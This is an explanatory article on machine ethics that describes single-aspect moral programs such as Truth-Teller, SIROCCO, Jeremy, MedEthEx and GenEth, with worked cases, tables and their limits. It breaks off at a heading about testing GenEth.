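# Software that implements a single aspect of moral decision-making, and its limits

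## What a single-aspect moral program is and what a general moral agent would need

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral considerations into the decisions of software and robots. Since the 1990s they have written programs that look up precedents for an ethics case, weigh a few duties against each other, or stop a robot from taking a forbidden action. Each of these is a single-aspect system, which handles one moral consideration, or one step of moral decision-making, and leaves the rest to people or to other software. A general moral agent would have to notice what matters morally in an open range of situations, weigh it, act on it and answer for the result.

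A hospital case illustrates the difference between a single-aspect program and a general moral agent. Suppose a patient refuses a drug. A program like the one the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built can rank the options, such as accepting the refusal or trying again to persuade the patient, by three duties: to do the patient good, to avoid harm and to respect the patient's own choice. But a person has to enter the options and how each one fares on each duty. The ranking also depends on human judgement. According to Discover, ethicists train the Andersons' robot by entering examples of appropriate behaviour, from which a learning algorithm derives a general principle.

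A nurse on the evening round has to notice for herself that a moral question has arisen before she can weigh any duties. If a patient pushes his cup of tablets to the far side of the tray and says he is tired, it may mean nothing. But yesterday's dose may have made him sick, or he may be confused, or he may have decided that he wants no more treatment and be waiting for someone to ask.

### The steps of a moral decision

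The nurse's evening divides into nine steps, though the division is somewhat artificial because real decisions often return to earlier steps. For example, she may learn about the nausea only after she has asked about the refusal, and then her options change. The division is still useful because it shows how much of the work the duty-ranking program takes over.

| Step | On the ward | Who does it when the program is in use |
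|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Seeing that untouched tablets may be a refusal | The nurse |
| Describing the situation | Finding out whether the patient understands what the drug does | People, who turn the answer into scores |
| Identifying options | Accept the refusal, ask again, call the doctor, offer another drug | People |
| Predicting effects | Estimating what a missed dose will do | People |
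| Judging | Deciding how good or bad each option is | The program |
| Resolving conflicts | Setting the patient's choice against his health | The program |
| Acting | Taking the tablets away, or staying to talk | People |
| Justifying | Explaining the choice to the doctor or the family | People, with the program's principle to cite |
| Revising one's standards | Concluding later that the ward presses patients too hard | People, who can supply new training examples |

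A system can be single-aspect in two ways. It may cover only one or two rows of the table, like a simulator that predicts the effects of a robot's next move. Or it may cover several rows but count only one kind of moral consideration, like a program that adds up pleasure and ignores promises.

The task in the first row is the hardest to give to software. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, calls the difficulty the "frames problem". According to an article in the student magazine Yale Scientific, written with his help, a system has to recognise that it is in a morally significant situation, decide which information bears on the decision and whether it has enough, and realise when it has applied every consideration that it should. A person who types a ready-made case into a program has already done most of this.

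*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey from the University of Zurich, sorts contributions to the field into four types. Some represent a theory, a dilemma or a set of expert guidelines in a form that a machine can use. Others select which elements to include in a system, judge an action, or choose an action and sometimes carry it out. The survey's definitions of judging and choosing both start from a given scenario and a given set of possible actions, so someone must already have noticed the situation, described it and listed the options. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach described the field's experimental work to that date as "a few experiments implementing aspects of moral decision-making within computer systems".

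### Four types of ethical theory

A program that makes moral judgments needs a standard, and most designers have taken theirs from moral philosophy. Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguish four main types of theory and illustrate three of them with one scene, in which a group of teenagers harasses an elderly man on the subway and a resolute woman comes to his aid.

Consequentialists call an action good if it maximises well-being. On this view, the woman did right because the pain and humiliation she prevented outweigh the teenagers' amusement. Act utilitarians apply that test to each act, while rule utilitarians follow the rules that would maximise well-being, even when a particular act that follows them does not.

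Deontologists ask whether an action follows the applicable rules or duties, and the woman fulfilled a duty to help people in distress. Intentions matter to deontologists in a way they do not to consequentialists. If John tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth because he is misinformed, a Kantian will still call his action wrong.

Virtue ethicists look at the character that an action expresses, and they praise the woman's benevolence and courage. Few designers have tried to program virtue ethics. It is unclear what a machine's character would be, and even repeated kind actions do not show that an agent is kind unless we know the reasons behind them.

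Particularists doubt that any general principle fits every situation. Rules and precedents can guide a judgement, but a feature that matters in one case may matter differently, or not at all, in another. A program that followed this view would have to account for the whole context of each case. Tolmeijer and colleagues think methods that compare a new situation with stored cases come closest to doing this.

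Engineers encounter these theories as constraints on a system. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, separate hard constraints, which a system must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. This matches philosophers' distinction between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. *Why Machine Ethics?* suggests that with the right constraints and the right formulas for settling conflicts, a designer would get a machine with "bounded morality", which behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits what the designers predicted. That condition is easy to satisfy only in a narrow field. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* makes the related point that one theory can dominate a single domain, as a short list of duties does in medicine or cost and benefit do in finance,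 but a system that worked across several domains would have to balance many frameworks at once.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Choosing a moral theory does not settle how to implement it in a machine. The standard answer comes from *Artificial Morality* (2005), in which the philosopher Colin Allen, the consultant Iva Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

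In a top-down approach, people state the principles and programmers translate them into a procedure. The principles might come from utilitarianism, the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's three laws for his fictional robots. Such a system behaves predictably, and its designers can use existing moral knowledge instead of generating it. But people rarely write down moral knowledge in enough detail for a machine, so the programmer has to interpret it and may lose or distort some of it. Rules also conflict with each other. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that strict rules need an amendment for every exception, so they tend to grow extremely long.

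In a bottom-up approach, the designers supply examples, rewards or an environment, and the system learns how to behave without anyone having to state the principle in advance. Neural networks trained on labelled judgements work this way, as do simulated populations of programs that evolve under selection. The system may learn the wrong rule, or one that fits its examples but fails on cases unlike them. People also still make moral judgements when they choose the data and decide which behaviour to reward, even if no one writes those judgements down as rules.

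Hybrid approaches combine top-down and bottom-up methods, but the parts are hard to fit together. Allen later argued that people work this way too. In an article on the ethics of unmanned systems (Austrian Ministry of Defence, 2010), he described moral agency as a mixture of bottom-up and top-down processes that often run on different time scales. In his account, a person asks what questions she can before acting and returns to the rest afterwards, hoping to do better next time. He thought engineers were a long way from building anything so sophisticated.

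(The word "hybrid" has a second use in this literature. Tolmeijer and colleagues also apply it to machines that combine two ethical theories, for instance by following rules and turning to utility only when the rules conflict. Such a machine can be top-down throughout.)

According to *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023), top-down methods were mainstream in AI safety until recently, but some newer systems go to the other extreme and infer moral preferences entirely from human behaviour or text.

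### How much of a moral agent a machine can be

The approaches describe how designers put ethics into a machine. What kind of agent results is a separate question, and the field most often quotes the answer of James Moor (2006), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who sorted agents into four levels. He illustrated the levels again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

Ethical-impact agents have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robotic camel jockeys of Qatar also qualify because they reduced the demand for child riders. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine must hand over the right amount, and an aircraft's warning device must alert the pilots when the ground is near, but neither machine contains a representation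 of honesty or of the value of life.

Explicit ethical agents represent moral principles or knowledge and reason with them. Moor describes them as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". His examples are Asimov's fictional robots, which consult their three laws before they act, and Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, which cannot kill a human even under orders. The highest category, full ethical agents, is modelled on normal adult humans. Like explicit agents, full agents make judgements about a wide variety of situations, but they also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will.

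Moor recommended the explicit agent as the target for research, since implicit agents are too modest a goal and full agents may never exist. He also expected that a robot might decide well in some situations and poorly in others, and that good justifications from it would establish its competence only in the area they covered. Most single-aspect systems have at most this limited competence, in a narrow area. Many of them represent a duty or a principle explicitly, which puts them above implicit agents such as the cash machine, but they fall short of Moor's definition of an explicit agent, which also includes handling "a variety of situations".

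Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never says what a moral agent is, which leaves it open to dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. They turn to the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma, who gives four conditions. A moral agent must be an agent, meaning something whose intentional mental states can lead to actions. It must also be capable of free choice, be able to deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases, the clear examples that fix what a rule means.

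Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* illustrates the conditions for moral agency with examples. A dog is an agent and a tree is not, because growing leaves is not something the tree does. Someone whom another person has drugged into helpless rage has not chosen his behaviour freely. Understanding moral rules requires several abilities. An agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles, for example that one must not intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must recognize the facts that make a rule relevant, for example that pointing a loaded gun at a person's head makes the rule against harm relevant. It must also apply rules correctly in clear cases, for example by concluding that the rule governing murder forbids setting fire to a person.

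The nurse used the ability to pick out the relevant facts when she looked at the tray. The duty-ranking program can return correct verdicts in textbook cases, and to that extent it imitates the last of Himma's conditions, but only after someone else has found the facts. Himma ties all of his conditions to accountability, because he takes a moral agent to be one whom others can reasonably praise or blame. He thinks accountability presupposes consciousness, but other philosophers, including Semler (2025), disagree.

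### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen set that dispute aside in their book *Moral Machines* (2009) and asked what a machine can do. They place technologies along two dimensions. Autonomy is what a system can do without direct human control. Sensitivity to moral considerations is the range of morally relevant inputs that can affect what it does. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but hardly any moral sensitivity. An advisory program in medical ethics may respond to several moral considerations, but it has no effect until a doctor reads its output.

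Wallach and Allen call the level that is low on both dimensions operational morality. At this level, the moral significance of a machine's behaviour rests entirely with the people who design and use it. A care robot can have operational morality even if it deals with patients who refuse medication, because its designers can foresee the refusal and program a response. Functional morality begins where designers can no longer foresee the situations the machine will face. The machine then needs some capacity of its own to assess and respond to moral challenges, and to regulate its behaviour in light of the harm it may do or the duties it may neglect. This standard is less demanding than Himma's, since a machine could meet it without consciousness or free will, but it still requires more than ranking options that somebody else has listed.

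A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected to the book's emphasis on autonomy. The reviewer pointed out that lifts are a kind of robot train, but they face no dilemmas about whom to run over because their enclosed shafts keep people off the track. Surgical robots can work in one of the most ethically constrained fields because a surgeon controls them throughout. The objection is especially strong for single-aspect systems, because a program that performs one step well may be all a task requires if people or the physical layout reliably take care of the other steps.

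How well that arrangement works depends on the step. We can compare seven systems or families of systems, each of which isolates a different aspect. Truth-Teller and its relative SIROCCO find comparable past cases. The Andersons' programs add up pleasure or weigh duties. The ethical governor blocks forbidden actions by armed robots, and the consequence engine predicts harm by simulating a robot's next moves. Programs for the doctrine of double effect distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. The Moral Machine experiment and work on kidney exchange combine many people's preferences, and Delphi, a language model, predicts what ordinary people would call right or wrong.

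## How Truth-Teller and SIROCCO find comparable ethics cases

In the 1980s some medical ethicists revived casuistry, which settles hard cases by comparing them with clear ones instead of deducing an answer from a theory. One of them, Carson Strong, set out a procedure in 1988. The ethicist lists the principles and duties that apply, the options, and the ways cases of this type can differ. For each option she then finds a paradigm, a real or invented case in which that option would be justified, and asks which paradigm the present case most resembles. For the patient who pushes his tablets away, one paradigm might be the case of a lucid man who understands what the drug does and declines it, and another might be the case of a man confused by fever.

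Case-based reasoning is an established computer science technique for judging a new situation by comparing it with stored past cases. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh used it in two ethics programs, neither of which recommends an action. Truth-Teller, which they first described in 1994, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO searches an archive of engineering ethics opinions for ones relevant to a new case.

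### What Truth-Teller needs to know

Truth-Teller cannot read a story, so a person has to translate each dilemma into a network of labelled items and links. McLaren and Ashley (1995) describe the network's contents in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*.

The network lists the actors: the person who must decide whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. It connects them by relationships from a list of about 80, such as attorney and client. The program groups these relationships under broader headings such as high trust or authority. The network also lists the possible actions, which always include telling the truth and not telling it, whether by lying or by keeping silent. Some cases include other actions. For example, Rick, who knows his father is having an affair, could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell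 his mother.

Each reason supporting an action falls under one of four headings based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm. The program also records how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it.

### Victor and Terry

Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, a little league coach, finds out halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over age, and wonders whether to ignore it.

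Victor's network contains four reasons for telling the client. She has a right to know about his inexperience and, as a consumer, a right to information about what she is buying. Telling her may also spare her some unknown future harm and earn Victor goodwill that benefits him later. His reasons for staying silent are money and professional status. Terry has two reasons to tell the league. The rules of the game should apply to everyone, and he would be showing children an example of honesty. His reasons for staying silent are to keep the team's competitive advantage and to spare Sammie distress.

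Truth-Teller begins by aligning the two networks. It pairs Victor's "tell the truth" with Terry's. The client's rights to disclosure and the rules of the game are different reasons, but both fall under fairness, so the program pairs them at that more general level. Terry's wish to set an example has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

The program then compares the strength of the reasons. Under its rule, one reason is stronger than another if it is more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none of them. Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience and Terry's duty to follow the rules are equally critical, and both are altruistic and principled. But a client relies on her lawyer, so the program rates Victor's reason high on trust and duty, while Terry's relationship with the players on other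 teams gets only an average rating. Victor's reason is therefore stronger. If each reason had rated higher than the other on a different quality, the rule would have ranked neither above the other.

Truth-Teller classifies the comparison before it prints anything. Victor and Terry share reasons for and against telling the truth, so their dilemmas count as comparable. The printed text lists the shared reasons, then gives arguments that each man has the stronger case for telling the truth. Victor's case is stronger because his client depends on him. Terry's is stronger because children are watching, the advantage he would gain by silence is probably small, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and unselfish, whereas Victor also hopes for goodwill.

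The contrast over goodwill is odd. The goodwill Victor expects in return for honesty is one more reason for him to tell the truth, yet the program's comparison counts it as weakening his case. That may be a fair way to assess his motives, but it is a poor way to assess what he ought to do.

Truth-Teller produces a different kind of text when it compares Victor's case with Josh's. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer who has killed two of his three former wives. The man asks where the third lives, and she is Josh's neighbour. The program puts the difference in stakes first, describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare because a life depends on Josh's answer, and leaves out the argument about who has the stronger reason to be honest.

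### How five ethicists graded the comparisons

One ethicist had scored an early version of Truth-Teller. For the 1995 evaluation, McLaren and Ashley recruited five ethicists, including Strong, and asked them to grade the texts as they would grade short answers by college undergraduates. Twenty of the texts were Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written two more. The graders knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. In a further test, they graded five comparisons of Victor with other characters as a single set.

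| Texts graded (mean scores out of 10) | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Human writers, 2 texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor and five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. But there were only two human texts, so the gap between the human and program scores is a rough estimate, and the people had not compared the same pairs of cases as the program. McLaren and Ashley acknowledged both problems and described the program as "somewhat successful". They thought the scores rose in the further test partly because keeping one case fixed made it easier for the graders to see what the program was doing.

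The graders' comments are more informative than their marks. Several complained that the program's comparisons included no "what if" questions. A human adviser would want to know whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, because that might remove the dilemma, but Truth-Teller uses only the facts it is given. The graders also distrusted some of the abstract matches. One questioned the program's pairing of gaining professional status with making money, which it based on the fact that both produce a benefit. Almost any two reasons will match if the headings they are grouped under are too broad.

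### SIROCCO and the engineers' ethics board

Someone has to give Truth-Teller both of the cases it compares. An engineer with a real problem often does not know which earlier case to look at, so McLaren and Ashley built SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) to find it.

SIROCCO's cases come from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). According to NSPE, the board dates from 1954, has seven licensed members, and has issued more than 650 opinions on how the society's code applies to particular circumstances. Each opinion sets out questions about a situation and then discusses them. In a recent one, the board considered whether an engineer acted ethically when he used AI-assisted drafting tools and reviewed the design only at a high level, and whether he should have told his client that he used them.

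McLaren got the idea for the program from the board's explanations of its decisions. Engineers must hold public safety paramount, but that principle does not specify how much danger is too much, what an engineer must do about it, or whether she may break a client's confidence. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argues that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to define such principles intensionally, by stating conditions from which to deduce when they apply. But when the board explains a decision, it often links a principle to specific facts. Over many opinions, these links amount to an extensional definition, which defines the principle by its instances. McLaren calls this operationalizing the principle.

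To use SIROCCO, a person first rewrites the story in the Engineering Transcription Language, a restricted vocabulary for stating who did what and in what order. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes the language as "limited but expressive". The program then retrieves candidate cases that share facts with the new one and compares their structure with that of the new case. It compares structure because two stories can contain the same facts with the roles reversed. A story about an engineer who hides a defect from her client would share most of its vocabulary with one about a client who hides a defect from his engineer, but the two stories raise different questions. The program outputs a list of code provisions and past cases that may be relevant.

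McLaren tested the idea by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked the information about how the board had tied principles to facts. The full program predicted the relevant principles and cases better, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions. McLaren and Ashley had reached the same result in an earlier paper, *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (2000), against methods that did not use the board's explanations. The results are good evidence that recording how experts apply a principle helps a computer find where that principle is relevant. But SIROCCO was compared only with other programs, so the results leave open whether it finds what an experienced board member would.

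### Why neither program gives a verdict

McLaren and Ashley chose not to make SIROCCO copy the board's conclusion from the closest past case, though this would have been easy. They made this choice largely because they class practical ethics with law as a "weak analytic domain", in which no formal proof can establish that a decision is correct, so people have to argue for it.

McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, considers ethical reasoning as hard as any task AI researchers face, partly because its principles are too abstract for the deductive tools that logicians and mathematicians prefer, and partly because philosophers have never agreed on a theory. The paper lists virtue theory, respect for persons, two forms of utilitarianism and prima facie duties as candidates. A programmer who builds in any one of them takes a side in that disagreement.

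These obstacles rule out a proof, but courts reach verdicts without proofs, and programs can try to predict those verdicts. ML Anthology lists a 2006 paper by Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus on predicting the outcome of legal cases from their text. A similar program could predict how the engineers' board would rule, much as Delphi later learned to predict ordinary people's verdicts from examples.

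An engineer would learn from such a prediction what seven colleagues would probably say, but those colleagues might be wrong. The society's code once banned competitive bidding, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court struck the ban down as a restraint of trade. An archive of opinions contains outdated rulings as well as sound ones, and a program that measures similarity cannot distinguish them, so someone has to decide whether a precedent should still be followed.

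There is also a moral reason to leave the verdict to a person: the engineer who signs the drawings is responsible for them, and she cannot pass that duty to a program. This would be true even if the program were very accurate, but it doesn't require the program to withhold an opinion. If a colleague told her bluntly what he would do, the decision would still be hers. The worry is that she might stop thinking once she had an answer. A list of precedents may keep her thinking, or she may copy the first one. McLaren and Ashley's evaluations measured the quality of comparisons and retrieval, not how people used them, so they don't show which is more likely.

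### What has replaced hand-coded precedents

*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes the most direct successor, a tool for professional ethics committees that uses a language model to do the encoding. It builds on McLaren's work and uses the same board's opinions. The model extracts nine kinds of component from a case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, and formal definitions limit what it may put under each. In the opinion on AI drafting tools, it found 18 obligations and identified a conflict between delivering on time and validating the work. A user now edits the encoding instead of writing it, and at each stage of this case checked the results, rewrote some definitions and approved new categories. This was easier than encoding a new dilemma would be, because the text of the opinion already included the board's analysis and conclusions.

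Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested the retrieval on 119 cases. Their methods recovered the board's cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. They also beat a stronger baseline that compared whole sections of the opinions using embeddings, which are numerical representations that place similar passages close together. In Rauch (2026), *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, evaluators with engineering training found all five of the tool's views of a case helpful.

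Other researchers skip the encoding. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) gave language models 51 dilemmas in scientific research, written in plain prose, on matters such as authorship and informed consent. Each dilemma came from a site that also published a short expert opinion on how to resolve it. The model produces its own answer without anyone having to retrieve a precedent.

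Software for finding legal precedents still uses the two-stage search, but with newer methods. In *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval*, Arulanandam and de Silva (2026) use a language model to divide judgments into facts, issues, decision and reasoning. Their system first gathers candidates by searching for shared words and similar meaning, then compares corresponding sections, such as facts with facts.

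A high similarity score does not make a case a good precedent. *What Scores Miss* describes a drafting tool for UK judges that searches 4,000 judgments. When a legal expert graded its results, the highest-scoring passages often repeated the judge's input word for word. A judge who didn't notice could mistake her own earlier writing for independent support.

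## How the Andersons' programs add up pleasure and weigh duties

SIROCCO gives an engineer relevant precedents and leaves the verdict to her. Michael and Susan Anderson wanted programs that would reach a verdict themselves, once a person had identified the considerations at stake. Their first program counted only pleasure, while later ones weighed several duties using rules learned from ethicists' judgements.

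### Jeremy's moral arithmetic

The first program, Jeremy, is named after Jeremy Bentham, who thought of moral choice as a kind of arithmetic. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project website, dates it to 2004. Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which measures well-being by pleasure and displeasure. Under this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

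Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe the procedure. The user names each action and each person it affects. For each person, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three likelihoods: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results:

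net pleasure of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of (pleasure × likelihood)

Suppose Maria has a free Saturday. She could take Ben to a concert, which he would very likely love, though Carla might feel a little left out. Or she could invite both of them to lunch, and each would very likely enjoy it a little. Maria doesn't mind which she does.

| Option | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
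| Concert with Ben | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Lunch with both | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.6 |

Jeremy recommends lunch. Suppose Maria promised Ben the concert a month ago. The user can't enter a promise into the program, only the feelings that breaking it would cause. If disappointment would spoil Ben's lunch, his score for lunch falls to 0, the total falls to 0.8, and Jeremy recommends the concert. But if Ben has forgotten the promise, the scores don't change and Jeremy still recommends lunch. What people deserve or have consented to also affects the recommendation only if it changes how much somebody enjoys or suffers.

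The coarse scale causes a separate problem. Three people who will very likely be mildly pleased add 2.4 to the total, which outweighs the −1.6 from someone who will very likely suffer agony. A utilitarian could fairly blame the scale, since Bentham would have counted agony as far worse than −2. But a finer scale would not answer Anderson and colleagues' own objection that the theory could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

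They still think an ideal version of Jeremy could follow the theory at least as well as a person, because it would do the sums strictly and impartially, provided it had the same data a person would need. Someone has to predict how Ben and Carla will feel. The consequence engine later used simulation to make this kind of prediction in a limited way.

### Ross's duties and the missing ranking

The Andersons' second program, W.D., implements the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that no single principle could capture all our obligations. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he proposed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Under his theory, Maria's promise counts even if Ben has forgotten it.

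But Ross gave no procedure for cases where the duties conflict. If Maria's sister falls ill on Saturday, Maria has a duty to keep her promise and a duty to help, and Ross would tell her to use her intuition, which a program doesn't have. Anderson and colleagues think the lack of a procedure is a defect for people too, because anyone could justify what they already wanted to do by claiming that the duty supporting it mattered most.

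Anderson and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy, which is to give every duty in Ross's theory a fixed weight and add up the results, much as Jeremy adds up pleasure. They argued that fixed weights cannot express how duties relate to each other. We can check this claim with the cases they used to train their next program.

### How MedEthEx learned when to accept a refusal

When a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, as in the case on the nurse's ward, MedEthEx advises the health worker whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. Its duties come from three of the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. It leaves out the fourth, justice, which this dilemma does not involve.

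The user scores each option on each duty. For harm and benefit, the scale runs from −2 to 2. An option gets −2 on avoiding harm if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and 2 if it will probably prevent such harm. On autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting the refusal gets 2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if she doesn't. To make a fully autonomous decision, the patient must understand his condition and the likely consequences of refusal well enough. He must also be sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as lack of money, and of inner obstacles, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

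To train the program, the Andersons gave it four cases with the correct answers. In one, a man refuses, because of long-standing religious beliefs, an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. The correct answer is to accept his refusal. Accepting it scores −2 on harm, −2 on benefit and 2 on autonomy, while trying again to persuade him scores 2, 2 and −1. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one, which gives −4, −4 and 3. A positive difference means the duty favours the correct answer.

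| What the patient refuses, and why | Correct answer | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a deadly infection, because of religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that eases the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
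| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because, the doctor thinks, he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

No fixed weights can produce all four answers. Let h, g and r be the positive weights given to avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3r to be greater than 4h + 4g. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2g to be greater than 2r, so r must be less than h + g. But then 3r is less than 3h + 3g, so it can't be greater than 4h + 4g. The answers require autonomy to outweigh a man's death when the refusal is fully his own, but a much smaller harm to outweigh autonomy when the refusal isn't fully the patient's own.

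A rule with thresholds can express this, so the Andersons used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from labelled examples. The four cases are the positive examples, and the same cases with their two options swapped are the negative ones. The method searches for a set of clauses that covers every positive example and no negative one. Each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty, and one option counts as preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

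MedEthEx learned four clauses. Under the first, the program selects an option if it is at least 3 points better on autonomy, regardless of the other duties. Together, the clauses mean that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, she should accept it.

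The scoring scheme allows only 18 cases, since there are three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The Andersons trained the program on four, and the rule it learned covered the other 14. When the refusal is fully autonomous, as it is in nine cases, the answer is always to accept it. The answers for the other nine fit in a small table.

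| When the refusal is not fully autonomous | No harm from accepting | Some harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss in quality of life | Accept | Try again | Try again |
| Some loss | Accept | Try again | Try again |
| Large loss | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Suppose a missed dose will do some harm to the patient who pushed his tablets across the tray. The nurse should accept his refusal if it is fully autonomous and try again if it isn't, so the program's advice depends on whether she enters 2 or 1 for respect for autonomy. An interface based on ethicists' knowledge presents questions to help her choose the score, but she has to find out the answers at the bedside.

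MedEthEx shares this problem with other work in machine ethics. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, point out that researchers in the field usually assume, without saying so, that the ethical reasoning system already has complex and nuanced information.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a nurse who has to choose between "some" harm and "severe" harm faces much the same difficulty as a utilitarian who has to put numbers on happiness, which critics of utilitarianism often say nobody can do. The paper is defending a utilitarian alternative in which an artificial agent might eventually have one duty, to satisfice expected welfare. To satisfice is to pick an option that is good enough, though not necessarily the best.

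### From advice to action with EthEl and GenEth

The Andersons began with an adviser because people can supply the information it lacks and can ignore its advice, and because the public would probably accept it more easily than a machine that acted by itself. Their next program, EthEl, does act by itself. It decides when to remind an elderly person to take medication, and when to tell a doctor or other overseer that the person has refused.

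The Andersons ran it on a Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot that they deployed in 2010. Discover describes the machine as the first ethically programmed robot. The overseer enters in advance when each dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how quickly. The scores for harm and benefit then change as the hours pass, so the robot may accept a refusal at noon but remind the patient again or call the overseer by evening. Nobody has to score each refusal as it happens, but the calculation doesn't take into account whether yesterday's dose made the patient sick.

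In MedEthEx, the Andersons fixed the duties before the learning began. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a tool that lets ethicists build up the list of duties as they go. The tool starts with no duties and treats all actions as equally good. An ethicist enters a case, the features that matter in it, and which of two actions is better. The program then infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action, or to minimise it if it is present in the worse one.

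Their worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, and the car should leave him in control. The two options differ only in how far they respect the driver's autonomy, so the first rule that GenEth produces is based only on autonomy. That rule gives the wrong answer in the second case, where the driver keeps drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead and the car should take over.

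GenEth deals with this by starting again from minimums so low that every case passes, then raising them until no negative case does. If that also excludes a positive case, the program adds a new clause for it. After the second case the rule has two clauses, and the new one favours whichever option better keeps the car in its lane. In the third case, a driver is speeding towards a hospital with a passenger. This case adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people, but doesn't change the rule. After six cases the rule has five clauses. Under this rule, the car should keep in lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and stop the driver from speeding unless he may be trying to save a life.

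If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicists must have left out a feature or used a scale too coarse to show the difference. Few ways of arguing about ethics force people to be this explicit about where two cases differ. In the driving example, the ethicists had to extend the scale for imminent harm when they reached a case in which sudden braking would cause a vehicle behind to hit the car.

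However, the driving rule can contradict itself, although this doesn't happen in any of the six cases. Suppose the driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic control would keep the car in the lane. Under one clause, any option that does better at staying in lane is preferable, regardless of the other duties. Under another, any option that does better at preventing imminent harm is preferable. The rule therefore makes taking control and leaving the driver alone each preferable to the other.

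Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle based on so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine it. If an ethicist entered the case of the swerving driver, the learner would have to tighten the clause about lanes, but someone has to think of that case first. MedEthEx avoids this problem only because its scoring scheme leaves 18 cases to consider.

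### Testing GenEth against five ethicists

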